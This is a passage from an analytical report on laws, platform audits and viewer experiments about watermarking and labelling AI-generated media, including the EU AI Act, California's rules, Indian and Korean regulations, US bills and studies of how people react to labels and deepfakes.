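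These services also must not let people remove or suppress the label or metadata. This rule could apply to Leo's app if it counts as an online intermediary offering tools to create or alter synthetic media. It would be harder to apply to a program that runs entirely on his computer.

In India, social networks with more than five million registered users must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answers, and label the uploads that users say are synthetic. If Leo lied about his upload, the network would have to show that it had made a proper effort to catch him. A network that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic media through can lose its immunity from liability for what users post, which could cost a large network far more than a modest fine. The rules don't set a separate fine for Leo, but he would still be subject to ordinary criminal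 and civil law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products that use it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and label its output. If the output could pass for real, they must make it clear that AI generated it. An ordinary user such as Leo is not an AI business, so the Act neither requires him to label the clip nor penalizes him for removing its label.

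The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government can fine a business directly for failing to give the advance notice. If a business fails to label its output, the government normally orders it to correct the problem first and fines it only if it disobeys. The government also said it would hold off on fines for at least a year, so a company that broke the rules in 2026 risked more from bad publicity than from the penalty.

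### Two bills in the US Congress

No U.S. federal law imposes a general duty to mark AI-generated content. The COPIED Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would require federal standards for provenance information. It would also require makers of AI tools to support machine-readable provenance and, where feasible, protect it from easy removal.

The bill would also forbid people to knowingly remove or alter this information to further an unfair or deceptive act in commerce. The ban might not cover Leo, because he was trying to hurt a politician and had nothing to sell. Large platforms would face a wider ban that requires no proof of deception but exempts security research. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and the owners of affected content could all enforce the Act.

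Senator Brian Schatz's newer proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by requiring AI providers to embed both a conspicuous label and a machine-readable record in covered content. The record would identify the system, its version and the time of creation, but not the user. Platforms would have to label content that carries the record and keep the record intact, even when a user shares the content on another platform. They would also have to make a good-faith effort to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

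The FTC would enforce these duties and could create a safe harbour for companies that follow its chosen standards. Separate prohibitions would apply to anyone who does one of the following:

- adds provenance information he knows to be false, with the intent or substantial likelihood of deceiving somebody
- knowingly distributes AI content without its required mark, or other content with a false AI mark, for financial benefit
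- deliberately offers a tool designed or marketed mainly for removing or forging the marks, subject to further tests about promotion and deception

Removing a mark is not on this list. Leo added no false information and made no money, so he would probably escape liability. He could be liable if he had earned advertising revenue from the clip or replaced the AI mark with a forged camera signature. The app's maker would be more likely to be liable because it advertised the app for removing AI marks, though the government would still have to show the required link to deception.

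The penalties for these fraud and tool offences resemble those of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A court could award up to $2,500 for each act, device or service, or up to $25,000 for each violation. It could triple the award against someone who offended again within three years. But the bill omits the copyright law's minimum awards, so a judge could order very little.

Only government officials and the AI providers or platforms harmed by a violation could sue under these provisions, which excludes the mayor. Researchers could remove or add marks in good faith to test them, and nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions would have a partial exemption.

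Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. Senators could then reintroduce them, as they did with the COPIED Act.

### What have legislators usually proposed?

The emphasis on companies in the newest laws differs from what many American legislators intended. Fábrega and colleagues searched for US and EU legislation on AI marking and disclosure published from January 2022 to 3 January 2025. They found 43 documents: 32 from American states, ten federal bills and the EU's AI Act. Two researchers classified the documents by the content covered, the duties imposed and the penalties stated.

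Of the 43 documents, 26 placed duties on users of AI and 14 on providers, and some placed duties on both. "Users" usually meant people who used AI for a particular purpose, and 17 documents concerned political communication or advertising. A duty to put a disclaimer on a campaign advertisement applies to an identifiable sponsor, but it is much less useful against somebody like Leo, who has already decided to hide what he did.

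Seven documents prohibited removing disclosures. Fábrega and colleagues report that only Ohio's bill limited the ban to people who intend to conceal that the content was AI-generated. That count seems slightly too low, since the COPIED Act's ban for ordinary users also depends on deception. Either way, few legislators had tried to distinguish someone who removes a disclosure to hide a fake from someone who loses it by compressing a file.

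Of the 43 documents in the study, 22 stated no penalty, 13 set a monetary penalty, and eight treated a breach as a violation of an existing statute. Because these three groups account for all 43, the four documents that only called for standards, and so created no disclosure duty, seem to be among the 22. If so, 18 of the other 39 set out a disclosure duty but stated no penalty for breaking it.

Detection received even less attention. Only two of the 14 documents that required imperceptible marks or metadata mentioned how anyone would detect them, and both were from California. A watermark that nobody could detect might have satisfied the literal wording of the other 12. Some also required marks on every output, which is impossible when a chatbot's correct answer is a single letter.

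Only seven of the 43 documents had become law, so the counts are better evidence of what legislators wanted than of what the law requires. Five of those seven put duties on users. The sample also ends before October 2025, when California extended its law to platforms and device makers. It leaves out Asia, where China's rules had banned the removal of AI labels since January 2023.

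## Are the marks being applied, preserved and enforced?

A viewer benefits from a mark only if a generator or camera adds it, every service that handles the file keeps it, and somebody displays it or offers a way to check it. Journalists and researchers have tested these steps separately and found that marks go missing at each one. The losses they measured happened because companies didn't add, keep or read the marks, not because someone like Leo stripped them.

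### AI generators

Before the European and Californian duties began, 38 per cent of image generators added watermarks, according to *Content Authentication & Provenance*. The figure appears to come from an audit of 50 widely used generators by Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in which case it means 19 of the 50. This count gives a minor app the same weight as ChatGPT, so the share of AI pictures with a watermark may have been quite different.

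The largest companies now mark much more of what they generate. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company added Google's SynthID watermark to images in May 2026 and opened a public tool that checks a picture for both marks. On 31 July it extended the watermark and the tool to audio. If the tool finds neither mark, the result is inconclusive about where the file came from.

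There are still gaps. OpenAI does not mark the output of some older image models that it plans to retire soon, and coverage varies when customers use its models through Microsoft's cloud service. The tool recognises only OpenAI's own output, even though Google uses the same kind of watermark. OpenAI lets newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators apply for a higher limit on checks, but it excludes commercial fraud prevention, so an insurer that wanted to screen every photograph sent with a claim would have to stay within the normal limit.

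Text marking is much newer. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text and gave the EU AI Act as the reason. Anthropic chose to watermark text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking the output of every model it has launched in the EU since 2 August, with older models to follow. OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text in October, but only in the EU. Developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can switch the watermark on anywhere.

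A company can add a text watermark and still fail to find it later. OpenAI tested its detector with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts. That is ten times the false positive rate Google used in its tests of image watermarks. Even so, the detector found the watermark in only 69 per cent of Spanish texts and 42.2 per cent of Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in languages where detection was weaker, which helped. Only approved organisations, mainly research and academic institutions, can use the text detector, so a teacher or an editor can't check an essay with it.

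### Cameras and phones

Camera makers started earlier but have moved more slowly. In mid-2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported that Leica and Nikon had begun adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. Manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to use the credentials, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to produce them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached credentials only to pictures edited with AI.

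The Pixel 10 was a bigger step because Google built the credentials into a phone for the general public. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by a group that promotes the standard, also mentions a professional Sony video camera. A year after the Pixel's launch, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) named Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google as companies using Content Credentials.

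Apple's Reference Image feature does not use C2PA, which Apple (2026) criticises for attaching provenance after the sensor has captured the picture. Apple argues that an attacker can then compromise any later step without the viewer being able to tell. Its system also places the time of capture between two timestamps from Apple's servers, whereas a C2PA camera may rely on the phone's clock. This design requires everybody to trust Apple. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that even the photographer's anonymity depends on the company's cloud.

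Few photographs are likely to carry Apple's signature soon. Apple (2026) offers the feature only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199 and went on sale on 18 September. Photographers have to turn on a special mode. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and people in the EU could view reference images but not take them. California's rule for devices made from 2028 requires a capture record by default where feasible. An optional mode would not satisfy that rule, so Apple may have to change the setting or the standard it uses.

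Apple has been more willing to share technology for marking AI output. Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images*, reported that the October software adds Google's watermark to pictures from Apple's Image Playground generator and to some photographs edited with AI. But the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark (WinFuture, *iOS-Fotos*, 2026), so the owner of a marked picture would have to check it somewhere else.

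### What happens after upload?

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with their default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see. One clip can't establish how often platforms label AI videos, but the fact that all eight removed the credentials suggests that stripping was routine.

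Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test at about the same time. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms labelled 169 (33 per cent). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. The companies that responded did not dispute the results.

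In March 2026 Indicator tried again with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives the overall results. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news organisations, explained many of the failures.

| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
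| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some images from Meta |

Much of the loss came from incompatible formats. Meta's generator wrote "AI-generated" into an ordinary metadata field without using Content Credentials, and LinkedIn did not check that field. Google and OpenAI both used Content Credentials but followed different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both the metadata field and Content Credentials. That would take little effort, and it might have brought LinkedIn and Pinterest much closer to labelling everything in the test.

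Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. These are still best-case figures, because the test used well-known generators and nobody tried to remove a mark. They also measure only whether platforms label pictures, not whether they preserve the marks. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and then discard the manifest, so anyone who downloads the picture gets an unmarked copy. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that some platforms read the data for internal purposes and show viewers nothing.

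The chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made depends partly on how often the platform labels AI-made content. Suppose, as before, that 30 per cent of items are AI-made and no human-made item has a false label. An unlabelled item would still have a 27 per cent chance of being AI-made at Instagram's labelling rate, compared with 12 per cent at LinkedIn's.

Platforms may also have a commercial reason to label slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who says that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that earns money from attention could therefore lose revenue by labelling AI media well.

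TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) credited TikTok with labelling more than three billion items as AI-generated. That total includes labels added by creators and labels based on watermarks, so it doesn't show how many manifests TikTok read. It also can't be converted into a rate without the number of AI items TikTok missed. Committee membership is weak evidence of good practice, since Meta was already a member when Instagram came last in Indicator's test.

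### News photographs

A photograph like Alice's almost never reaches readers through a news site with its history intact. IPTC's monitoring project, Metawatch, fetches images from websites and checks each one for a manifest. By 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images had one, or 0.22 per cent, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. The other 11 came from seven news sites, in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. IPTC does not explain alongside the results how it chooses sites or images, so 0.22 per cent is not a reliable estimate for news photography in general. The count was four in mid-May, but a couple of extra sites could account for the increase when the numbers are this small.

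OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers, although a photographer could have taken one of the Adobe-signed pictures with a C2PA camera before editing it. The credentials that reached readers were therefore more likely to identify an AI image than to authenticate a photograph.

Metawatch examines the published file, so it can't distinguish a photograph that never had credentials from one whose publisher stripped them. Two of the 15 manifests no longer passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and the other belonged to an image that had been altered after signing. IPTC says such changes typically happen when a delivery network compresses pictures to make pages load faster.

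At rates close to this, a few forgeries could do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of 9,000 genuine pictures and 1,000 fakes, a rate of 0.22 per cent would mean that about 20 of the genuine pictures had credentials. If ten of the fakes had forged credentials, they would make up about a third of all the pictures a reader could "verify".

### Can people check the marks?

Outsiders can easily test whether companies are meeting California's duty to offer a free detection tool. In August 2026, soon after the duty took effect, Indicator and WITNESS tested 13 companies whose products appeared popular enough for the law to cover: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the makers of the Grok chatbot, and four specialists in AI avatars or audio.

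Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the others had a tool that correctly identified every test image from its own generator. Indicator used outside estimates of web traffic, so a company near the threshold might argue that the law doesn't cover it, though this would be hard for a company the size of Google or Microsoft to argue.

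At that point, the missing tools were mainly a problem under Californian law, because the EU's grace period for existing systems had not yet ended. A provider that still had no detector on 5 December would have been in breach of the Californian law for 126 days and, at $5,000 a day, could owe $630,000. For the largest of these companies, building and running a good detector may well cost more than that.

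### What have regulators done?

No fine for a missing mark or label appears to be public under the European, Californian, Indian or South Korean rules. Most of the rules are too new to infer much from this. California's law and most of Article 50 have applied for four months, and the EU's marking duty for older systems has applied for three days.

South Korea's law is ten months old and still in its first year without fines. India's rules have been in force for nine and a half months. Their main sanction is the loss of a platform's immunity, which may not be tested until somebody sues over a particular post, so years could pass without penalties even if platforms don't comply.

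The EU's AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also warned that enforcement depends on member states appointing their authorities and giving them enough resources.

China has had its labelling rules for 15 months and has been the most active in enforcement. Its internet regulator runs regular clean-up campaigns, which have included action against accounts that posted unlabelled AI content. But campaign totals are a poor guide to compliance, because they usually combine missing labels with other offences, such as spreading rumours, and don't estimate how many violations the authorities missed.

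None of the audits measured deliberate evasion. Indicator and the Washington Post uploaded files with their marks intact, so every missing label in their tests was a failure by a generator or platform. These failures were usually not illegal, because the European and Californian duties had not yet taken effect. As long as platforms routinely strip marks, a missing mark is almost useless as evidence that somebody removed it on purpose. Better compliance by companies would make evaders easier to notice, even if it didn't stop any of them.

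### Did the deadlines change what companies did?

The evidence is strongest for text. Anthropic said it was acting to comply with the EU's law. OpenAI's behaviour is even stronger evidence, because the company used the same technology everywhere but turned it on by default for ChatGPT only where the law required it. Text watermarks also bring a company little obvious commercial benefit. Anthropic faced complaints that its watermark would make Claude's writing worse, though experts involved in drafting the EU's Code of Practice rejected that claim.

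The timing of other announcements is also consistent with companies responding to the law. OpenAI extended its watermark to audio two days before the August deadline, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee the same week. About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and 266 had signed by mid-November. Indicator found that some providers publicly committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect. Apple released its watermark a few weeks before the EU's December deadline, though it had presented the watermark in September among new features for checking whether images are authentic.

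The law seems to have sped up the marking of images, which companies had already begun. OpenAI was attaching Content Credentials two years before it had to, and Leica and Nikon began before ChatGPT existed. Companies had their own reasons, such as winning over news organisations or avoiding blame for election deepfakes. They could also anticipate the laws. California passed its act in 2024, so a "voluntary" step in 2025 may have been early compliance. The Content Authenticity Initiative acknowledges that regulation accelerated adoption in 2025, even though it has an interest in presenting its standard as succeeding on its own merits.

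The improvement on platforms between October 2025 and March 2026 is harder to attribute. It came before California's duty on platforms took effect, but just after the state passed it and after two embarrassing press investigations. Better marking by Google also made the platforms' job easier. Any of these could explain a higher score, and Indicator's two tests can't separate them.

A cleaner comparison should be possible once California's duties on platforms begin in January. Instagram didn't improve between the two tests, despite Meta's public promises and seat on the C2PA committee. If Instagram labels a much higher share of the same kinds of files in early 2027, the law will be the most likely reason.

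## Do viewers draw the right conclusions from marks and their absence?

Labels protect only people who notice them and understand what they mean. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in July 2025 that 85 per cent of adults supported labels on AI-generated content, but only 34 per cent had ever seen one. Many of the rest may never have been shown a label, because platforms labelled so little AI-generated content that year.

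### Belief, sharing and persuasion

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Some posts had no label, and the rest had a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

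In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations. That is a small effect, roughly enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to the 44th. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced it by 0.34.

The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment, although labels that didn't mention AI reduced it in the first. Disclosure laws mostly require labels about AI origin, so the labels they require may do little to reduce sharing. People also share things because they find them funny or relevant, so they may share a picture even if they doubt it. The labels' effects may also be smaller in a busy feed, since some participants missed the banner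 even with only one post to look at.

Labels may matter less when the content is an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

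The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. More than 90 per cent of people who received a label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

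These findings are compatible with those of Wittenberg and colleagues, because being AI-generated makes a picture of an event poor evidence but doesn't make an argument for paying athletes unsound. Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert, which ordinary labels don't do.

The Debrief describes another experiment, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, in which AI labels could make false science posts more credible and accurate ones less so. One study of just over 400 people shouldn't outweigh the larger experiments, but it suggests that a label's effect may depend on the subject.

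### Do labels help people tell true from false?

Every image in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, who judged news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw every AI image correctly labelled, and a third saw some labels missing or on the wrong images.

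Labels helped people a little in rejecting false claims illustrated by AI images. Participants rejected 84.9 per cent of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by human-made ones. They seem to have treated a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth. That tendency would help someone who puts a false caption on an old photograph, because the photograph correctly has no AI label.

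The researchers measured how well people separated true claims from false ones with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims he accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who is only guessing scores zero. The measure is useful because it distinguishes more trust from better-placed trust. If a label makes people believe everything more readily, H and F both rise and d′ may not change.

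The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the participants' average level of caution, this means accepting roughly 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and 40 and 25 per cent with them. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels clearly didn't produce the improvement legislators want.

Participants liked the labels anyway, and 75.7 per cent wanted them on social media. They were also suspicious of the labels. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3 per cent thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images, though the question's wording may have encouraged that answer.

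### The effect on unlabelled pictures

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some pictures makes unlabelled ones seem more genuine. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, half with AI images and half with real news photographs, and asked whether the events had happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

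An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the labelled images by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label had an almost identical effect. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 1.9 points, or 0.057 standard deviations.

Some of that extra trust was justified. Belief rose by 2.4 points for real photographs and by 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, and only the first increase was statistically significant. But the experiment was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

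Even a small increase in belief could matter on a platform that leaves most AI images unlabelled. If the 9.1-point fall for labelled images and the 1.9-point rise for unlabelled ones both held there, labels would reduce average belief in AI images only if the platform labelled more than about 17 per cent of them. With the lower estimate of the rise, which covers AI images alone, the threshold would be about 11 per cent. Instagram labelled 14 per cent in Indicator's March 2026 test. This comparison is rough, because people who rarely see labels may also infer less from their absence.

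Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such spillover from AI labels on news headlines, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The effect of the label itself can also depend on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, in which attributing a profile to AI reduced trust only if people thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing.

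Explaining the labels may not prevent the spillover. The same paper cites research on credibility warnings in which unlabelled items still gained credibility after participants had learned how the labelling worked. Labelling genuine items might work better. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that "Verified" labels counteracted the effect in an earlier study of fact-checking. This supports putting credentials on real photographs as well as labels on AI images.

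### Why does a known fake still influence people?

People can believe a warning that a video is fake and still rely on the video. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official appeared to confess to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Each confession had a real and a deepfake version.

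The table shows the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning about deepfakes | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
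| Influencer, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The figure was 10.4 per cent among people who watched the official's video with the incriminating words obscured. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

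Some participants may have judged the official as they would a character in a film, whose guilt doesn't depend on the film being real. The groups were also small, and each figure in the table is based on 34 to 60 people.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with much larger samples. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, a deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of causing a hit-and-run crash. A warning that the video was probably fake and its content likely to be false made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they remained more suspicious than people who had never seen the video. About half of the video's effect remained even when people were also told that the witness had fraud convictions.

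People may keep relying on the accusation because they want a complete account of the crash, and a warning discredits the accusation without identifying the driver, so they have no other account to use.

Damage to a reputation may be harder to undo than a false belief, though it may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on research in which fact-checks reduced belief in fake videos of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the harm had faded by the end of the week, but that would be little help to the mayor in Leo's clip if the election were the next day.

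### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier for liars to deny real evidence, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw different responses the politician might have made.

In experiments, politicians won more support by falsely calling a story about them misinformation than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may now give less protection against such denials.

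In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of objects being thrown from a White House window was probably AI-generated. His team had already indicated that it was real, the Associated Press reported. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. This video mattered little, but someone could deny real evidence of a crime in the same way.

A false label could make such a denial more persuasive, since the label appears to come from someone other than the accused. When Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers that the official's real confession was a deepfake, the share who relied on it to find him guilty was about 24 percentage points lower than without a warning. The effect was much smaller for the influencer and not statistically significant. Even so, the result for the official shows what someone might gain from a reversal attack that puts an AI label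 on a genuine recording.

### Signing genuine footage

Broadcasters can prepare for these denials by signing their footage before anyone disputes it. In an article on AI disinformation in Ukraine for the Japanese news site ITmedia, Nobuyoshi Kodera (2026) writes that people once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but now that AI video looks real, the harder task is to sign what is genuine. Reporting on a provenance summit held in Tokyo in October, Kodera links this change in expectations to the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster.

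In March 2022, a deepfake appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, but it was crude and probably fooled few viewers. If a broadcaster signed its real footage, it could show that a disputed recording was its own and that nobody had altered the protected parts since signing, but the signature wouldn't stop a better fake from spreading.

To do this for viewers at home, a broadcaster has to preserve the credentials from camera to screen. Kodera reports that Adobe's Premiere editing program supports the standard, but that specialist news-editing programs do not. Video servers, encoders and archive systems need to support it too. He says broadcasters must also measure how many credentials survive the process. If viewers learned to expect signatures, real footage that lost them along the way could look suspicious.

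Some evidence suggests that audiences respond to credentials. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,114 people, chosen to reflect the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person judged six article previews with images, with or without a provenance label. The labels made images seem more transparent and credible, and the preprint also reports that they increased trust in the source.

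That is evidence of more trust, which helps when the credential is accurate, but a convincing forged credential would presumably benefit too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of the provenance label with the credibility of the content. Showing people a label also doesn't measure how many of them would open a Content Credential on their own.

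Exaggerated publicity could lead more viewers to misplace their trust. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticises promotional material and public statements by C2PA's advocates that overstated what the technology delivers. Young and colleagues recommend that developers of public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and clearly distinguish any weaker ones they show. They also want research on how to display provenance without discrediting genuine media that has none.

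### Would knowing about penalties raise trust?

None of these experiments tested whether people trust marks more when they know that false marking is punishable. Viewers might reasonably expect a company facing a large fine to be careful about what it signs. They might also overestimate the protection if they hear about the fine but not how rarely anyone pays it.

Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of participants about the penalty, then show everyone a mixture of accurate and forged credentials. If the informed participants trusted both kinds more, the information would have increased their trust without making them better at telling the two apart. Knowing about the penalty can't by itself help anyone recognise a convincing forgery. Greater trust in credentials would be justified only if the penalty also made forged ones rarer, as in the earlier probability calculation, and a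 survey experiment can't measure whether it does.

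## Which adversaries do marks and penalties stop together?

Those who spread unmarked or falsely marked content range from someone reposting a funny clip to an intelligence agency. They differ in how much they stand to gain, how easily they can avoid the marks, and whether anyone can find and punish them. A gatekeeper (a company that content, money or tools must pass through) can sometimes stop people the courts can't reach.

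### Avoiding marks without removing them

Many of these people never need to remove a mark, because they can use a tool that doesn't add one. An open-weight image model runs on the user's own computer, and the program often adds the watermark in a separate step after generating the picture. In the code released with Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, a user could turn the watermark off by disabling a single line. Developers can instead train a watermark into the model's parameters so that it appears in every picture, but anyone who has the parameters can weaken the watermark by retraining the model. The software also won't attach a manifest unless somebody sets it up to sign one.

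A detector has no mark to find in a picture made this way. A ban on removing marks doesn't cover the picture, since nobody removed one, and in the deterrence formula the cost of defeating the mark is close to zero. Young and colleagues expect people to create more and more content offline on their own devices, where marking is hard to secure against hacking.

### The careless reposter

In July 2025 a TikTok account posted an AI-generated video that looked like home security footage of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline at night. Many viewers believed it was real, and it received more than 200 million views.

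Someone who passes on such a clip gains a little attention and usually doesn't care whether people know where it came from. If he records his screen or uploads the file to another platform, he may strip the manifest without noticing. He posts from his own account, so he would be easy to identify, but the EU's AI Act exempts personal use and most other disclosure laws don't cover him either. Fining so many people for honest mistakes would be unfair and impractical.

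The platform can do much more, because it could use a surviving watermark to retrieve the lost manifest. Young and colleagues see this kind of recovery as useful against unsophisticated adversaries, and a careless person isn't trying to evade it. The law can help by requiring platforms to do this, as California will from January. That may not slow the clip's spread, though, since Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share.

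### The commercial content farm

A content farm produces large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising money. Screen Culture and KH Studio, two YouTube channels, mixed real film clips with AI-generated images to make trailers for films that often didn't exist. Together they had more than two million subscribers and over a billion views.

Deadline, a news site that covers the film industry, investigated the channels in March 2025, and YouTube then cut off their advertising income. The channels began putting words such as "concept trailer" in their titles, and YouTube let them earn money again. The words later disappeared from the titles. Deadline reported that YouTube closed both channels in December.

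The channels labelled their videos when their income depended on it and stopped when the danger seemed to have passed, much as Swedish downloaders did after the 2009 copyright law. YouTube controlled both the audience and the payments, so it didn't need to identify the owners or prove anything in court. A government would have had a harder time because a farm can operate from anywhere. Screen Culture, for example, was based in India.

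Marks could help a platform find farms that use the large commercial generators. They may also reduce a farm's profits. If an average clip earned 50 cents and removing its watermark cost 10 cents, removal would take a fifth of the income. But a farm avoids this cost if it can get good enough pictures from an unmarked model. A platform's threat to withdraw advertisements is also weaker against an owner with hundreds of disposable channels, who can lose a few without much harm, and the platform earns money from those advertisements too.

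### The identifiable political campaign

In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, published a video that appeared to show Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, gloating about a government shutdown. Schumer had said the words in an interview with a news site, but the committee had used AI to make the footage. A small label in the corner disclosed the use of AI.

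A campaign can gain votes and donations from such a video, but it publishes in its own name, so it can't be anonymous. Since it has a bank account, lawyers and a reputation, even a moderate penalty should persuade it to comply with a disclosure duty. It could most easily get around the duty by using a label that few people will notice. Even a prominent label might not prevent the harm. Clark and Lewandowsky found that many viewers who had been told a confession was fake were still influenced by it.

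American law is also less of a threat than the number of state laws on election deepfakes suggests. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two such laws in California, one because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, and the other because it violated the constitutional protection of free speech.

Marks are more useful when a campaign denies having made a video or pays somebody else to release it. An identifier in the watermark could lead investigators to the account that generated the video, as call records led them to the consultant behind the fake Biden robocalls. Broadcasters and platforms that sell political advertising know who is paying for each advertisement, and they can also ask for provenance records before accepting it.

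### The overseas scam group

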